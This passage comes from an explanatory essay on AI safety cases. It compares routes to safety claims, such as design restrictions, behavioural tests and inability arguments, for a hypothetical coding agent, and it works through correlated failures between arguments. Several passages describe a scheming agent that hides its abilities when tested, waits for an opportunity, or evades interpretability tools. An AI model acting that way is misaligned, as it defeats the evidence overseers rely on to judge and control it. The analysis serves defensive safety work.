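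| Route | Coverage | Unverified steps | Testability | Durability | Visibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design restriction | All of one named harm, by the blocked path | Few: mainly that no other path exists | Good: engineers can attack it | Fair: abler agents may find other paths | Good for blocked attempts, poor for bypasses | Low to build, but the agent loses functions |
| Proof | Everything in the specification | Few but large: the specification and model fit reality | Partial | Good for the proof, fair for its assumptions | Poor unless somebody monitors the assumptions | High |
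| Behavioural tests | Behaviour in the tested situations | Several | Partial: planted faults and forecasts | Poor if the agent recognises tests | Good for common faults, poor for rare ones | Low to moderate |
| Inability | Performance on sample tasks | Several | Partial for task to ability, poor for ability to harm | Poor | Poor: a new ability may give no warning | Moderate |
| Inside evidence | Internal signs of the property | Several | Partial: mostly planted faults | Uncertain | Poor if the method misses a mechanism | High, and requires access to the model |
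| Honesty | Accuracy of answers, in part | Many | Partial | Uncertain: designed for very capable systems, but unproven | Poor where nobody can check the answers | Very high at present |

The durability of inside evidence is perhaps the hardest cell to fill in. A more capable model still has to compute its plans somewhere, but it might do so indirectly, in ways the tools don't detect. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this by training a model to evade the tools and seeing whether it succeeds.

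Adding up the cells for an overall score would be a mistake. A design restriction scores well in most columns, but its coverage is narrow, and high scores elsewhere can't make up for that if the claim is broad.

### The coding agent under two claims

Suppose a reviewer thinks the coding agent has a 1% chance of causing severe harm in a year. Deleting production data accounts for 0.1 percentage points. The other 0.9 come from other harms, such as leaking passwords or putting a security flaw into a customer's software.

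The company could support its claim in one of three ways:

- It gives the agent an account that can't delete data. The reviewer thinks this removes 95% of the risk from deletion and none of the rest.
- It runs realistic tests and finds no harmful behaviour. The reviewer thinks this justifies halving both parts of the estimate.
- It shows that the agent fails tasks such as breaking into other systems. The agent can obviously delete a table, so the risk from deletion stays the same, but the reviewer lowers the rest by 60%.

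| Route | Risk of severe harm from deleted data | Risk of severe harm of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 0.1% | 1% |
| Design restriction | 0.005% | 0.905% |
| Behavioural tests | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Inability | 0.1% | 0.46% |

The restriction on deletion is the best route for the narrow claim and the worst for the broad one. The numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would rank tests above inability for the broad claim. But even a perfect restriction would leave a 0.9% risk, so any route that removes more than a tenth of the total risk is better for the broad claim.

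The company could use a wider restriction, such as running the agent on an isolated computer and letting only a few trusted engineers read its output. That would rule out many more harms, but the agent could no longer maintain customers' databases.

The restriction also protects only customers who use the agent this way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends assessing each deployment separately, because an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk than it does with production credentials. If a customer gives the coding agent an administrator's account, the company loses its best argument about deletion even though the model is the same.

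### When do arguments add up?

If the reviewer accepted all three arguments and their reductions were independent, the risk of severe harm of any kind would fall to about 0.18%. But tests and inability arguments can both fail for the same reason, for instance if the agent recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do.

Arguments can support each other only if each is enough to support the claim by itself. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls these "alternative" arguments, and gives the example of using both tests and formal verification to show that a system is fit for use. "Complementary" arguments each cover a different part of the claim, so the claim needs all of them. If two complementary arguments each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 19%.

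Two independent alternative arguments that each fail 10% of the time both fail only 1% of the time. Now suppose that they share a bridge assumption, which is false with probability b, and that both fail if it is false. If it is true, each fails independently with probability q. The probability that both fail is then

b + (1 − b) × q²

Suppose 5 of the 10 percentage points come from the shared bridge, so b is 0.05. Each argument fails 10% of the time overall, so 0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, and q is about 0.053. The two arguments then fail together about 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often as if they were independent.

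| Number of arguments | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5 points come from a shared bridge | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% | 10% |

Dung and Mai explain why correlation matters so much by using the two extremes for ten arguments. The middle case is probably more realistic, and in that case arguments after the second help very little. With two arguments, halving q reduces the joint failure rate only from 5.3% to 5.1%, while halving b reduces it to about 2.8%. A company in this position should work on the shared bridge before it looks for a third argument.

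Dung and Mai also looked for shared weaknesses in practice by checking seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which a method might fail. Six of the methods are vulnerable if a system generalises dangerously from its safety training to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, which has a high safety tax. Training on another AI system's ratings and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one are both easy to add to current training, but they have exactly the same weaknesses. Using both may therefore protect against little more than using one.

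Debate combines better with representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that dangerous generalisation is the only one of the seven conditions that clearly threatens both. They call their analysis exploratory and don't estimate how often two methods would fail together. They also don't show that debate works, or that developers can combine it with current training methods.

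For the coding agent, a design restriction and behavioural tests are a better pair than two sets of tests. A forgotten administrator password could defeat the restriction without affecting the tests, while a full disk could expose a fault that the tests missed but leave the restriction intact. The two aren't completely independent, because a scheming agent might behave well in tests and then look for the password.

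### Should a company accept a weaker route?

Companies often have to choose between a weak argument and none, because nobody can write an exact specification for most severe harms. If a regulator accepted only direct certification, it would have to treat a carefully tested agent and an untested one alike, which would remove a reason to test. Evidence from inside a model can't always substitute for direct certification. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that such evidence isn't enough by itself to decide whether to deploy a system, and that people already benefit from systems they only partly understand.

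A weaker route is easier to accept when the possible harm is small. Barrett and colleagues say in their work on safety cases that the confidence a claim requires should rise with the stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends release criteria that depend on a system's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its field. The company could release the coding agent first to ten customers with working backups, and add more if few problems appear. Clymer and colleagues support this kind of staged release because developers can see isolated failures becoming more common before there are enough of them to cause a disaster.

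Staged release gives no warning of a failure that affects many systems at once. Agents waiting for a good opportunity would behave well through every stage. The lack of a better argument isn't evidence that the harm is unlikely.

Accepting weak arguments can also lower standards. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if independent people can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim. A fragile claim may be true, but people tend to treat it as better supported than it is. Seth and Sankarapu expect that once regulators accept such evidence, later rules will probably allow it too, but they don't claim to have proved this.

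As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators commission a "risk case" against the system from outside experts and consider it alongside the developer's safety case. This would help expose fragile claims, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

A weaker route is easiest to justify when people can reverse the harm and would notice the first failures. The company could reasonably rely on tests and a staged release to claim that its agent rarely makes the kind of mistake customers can undo from a backup. It should not claim that the agent will cause no severe harm of any kind, because the first visible sign that this claim was false might be the harm itself.
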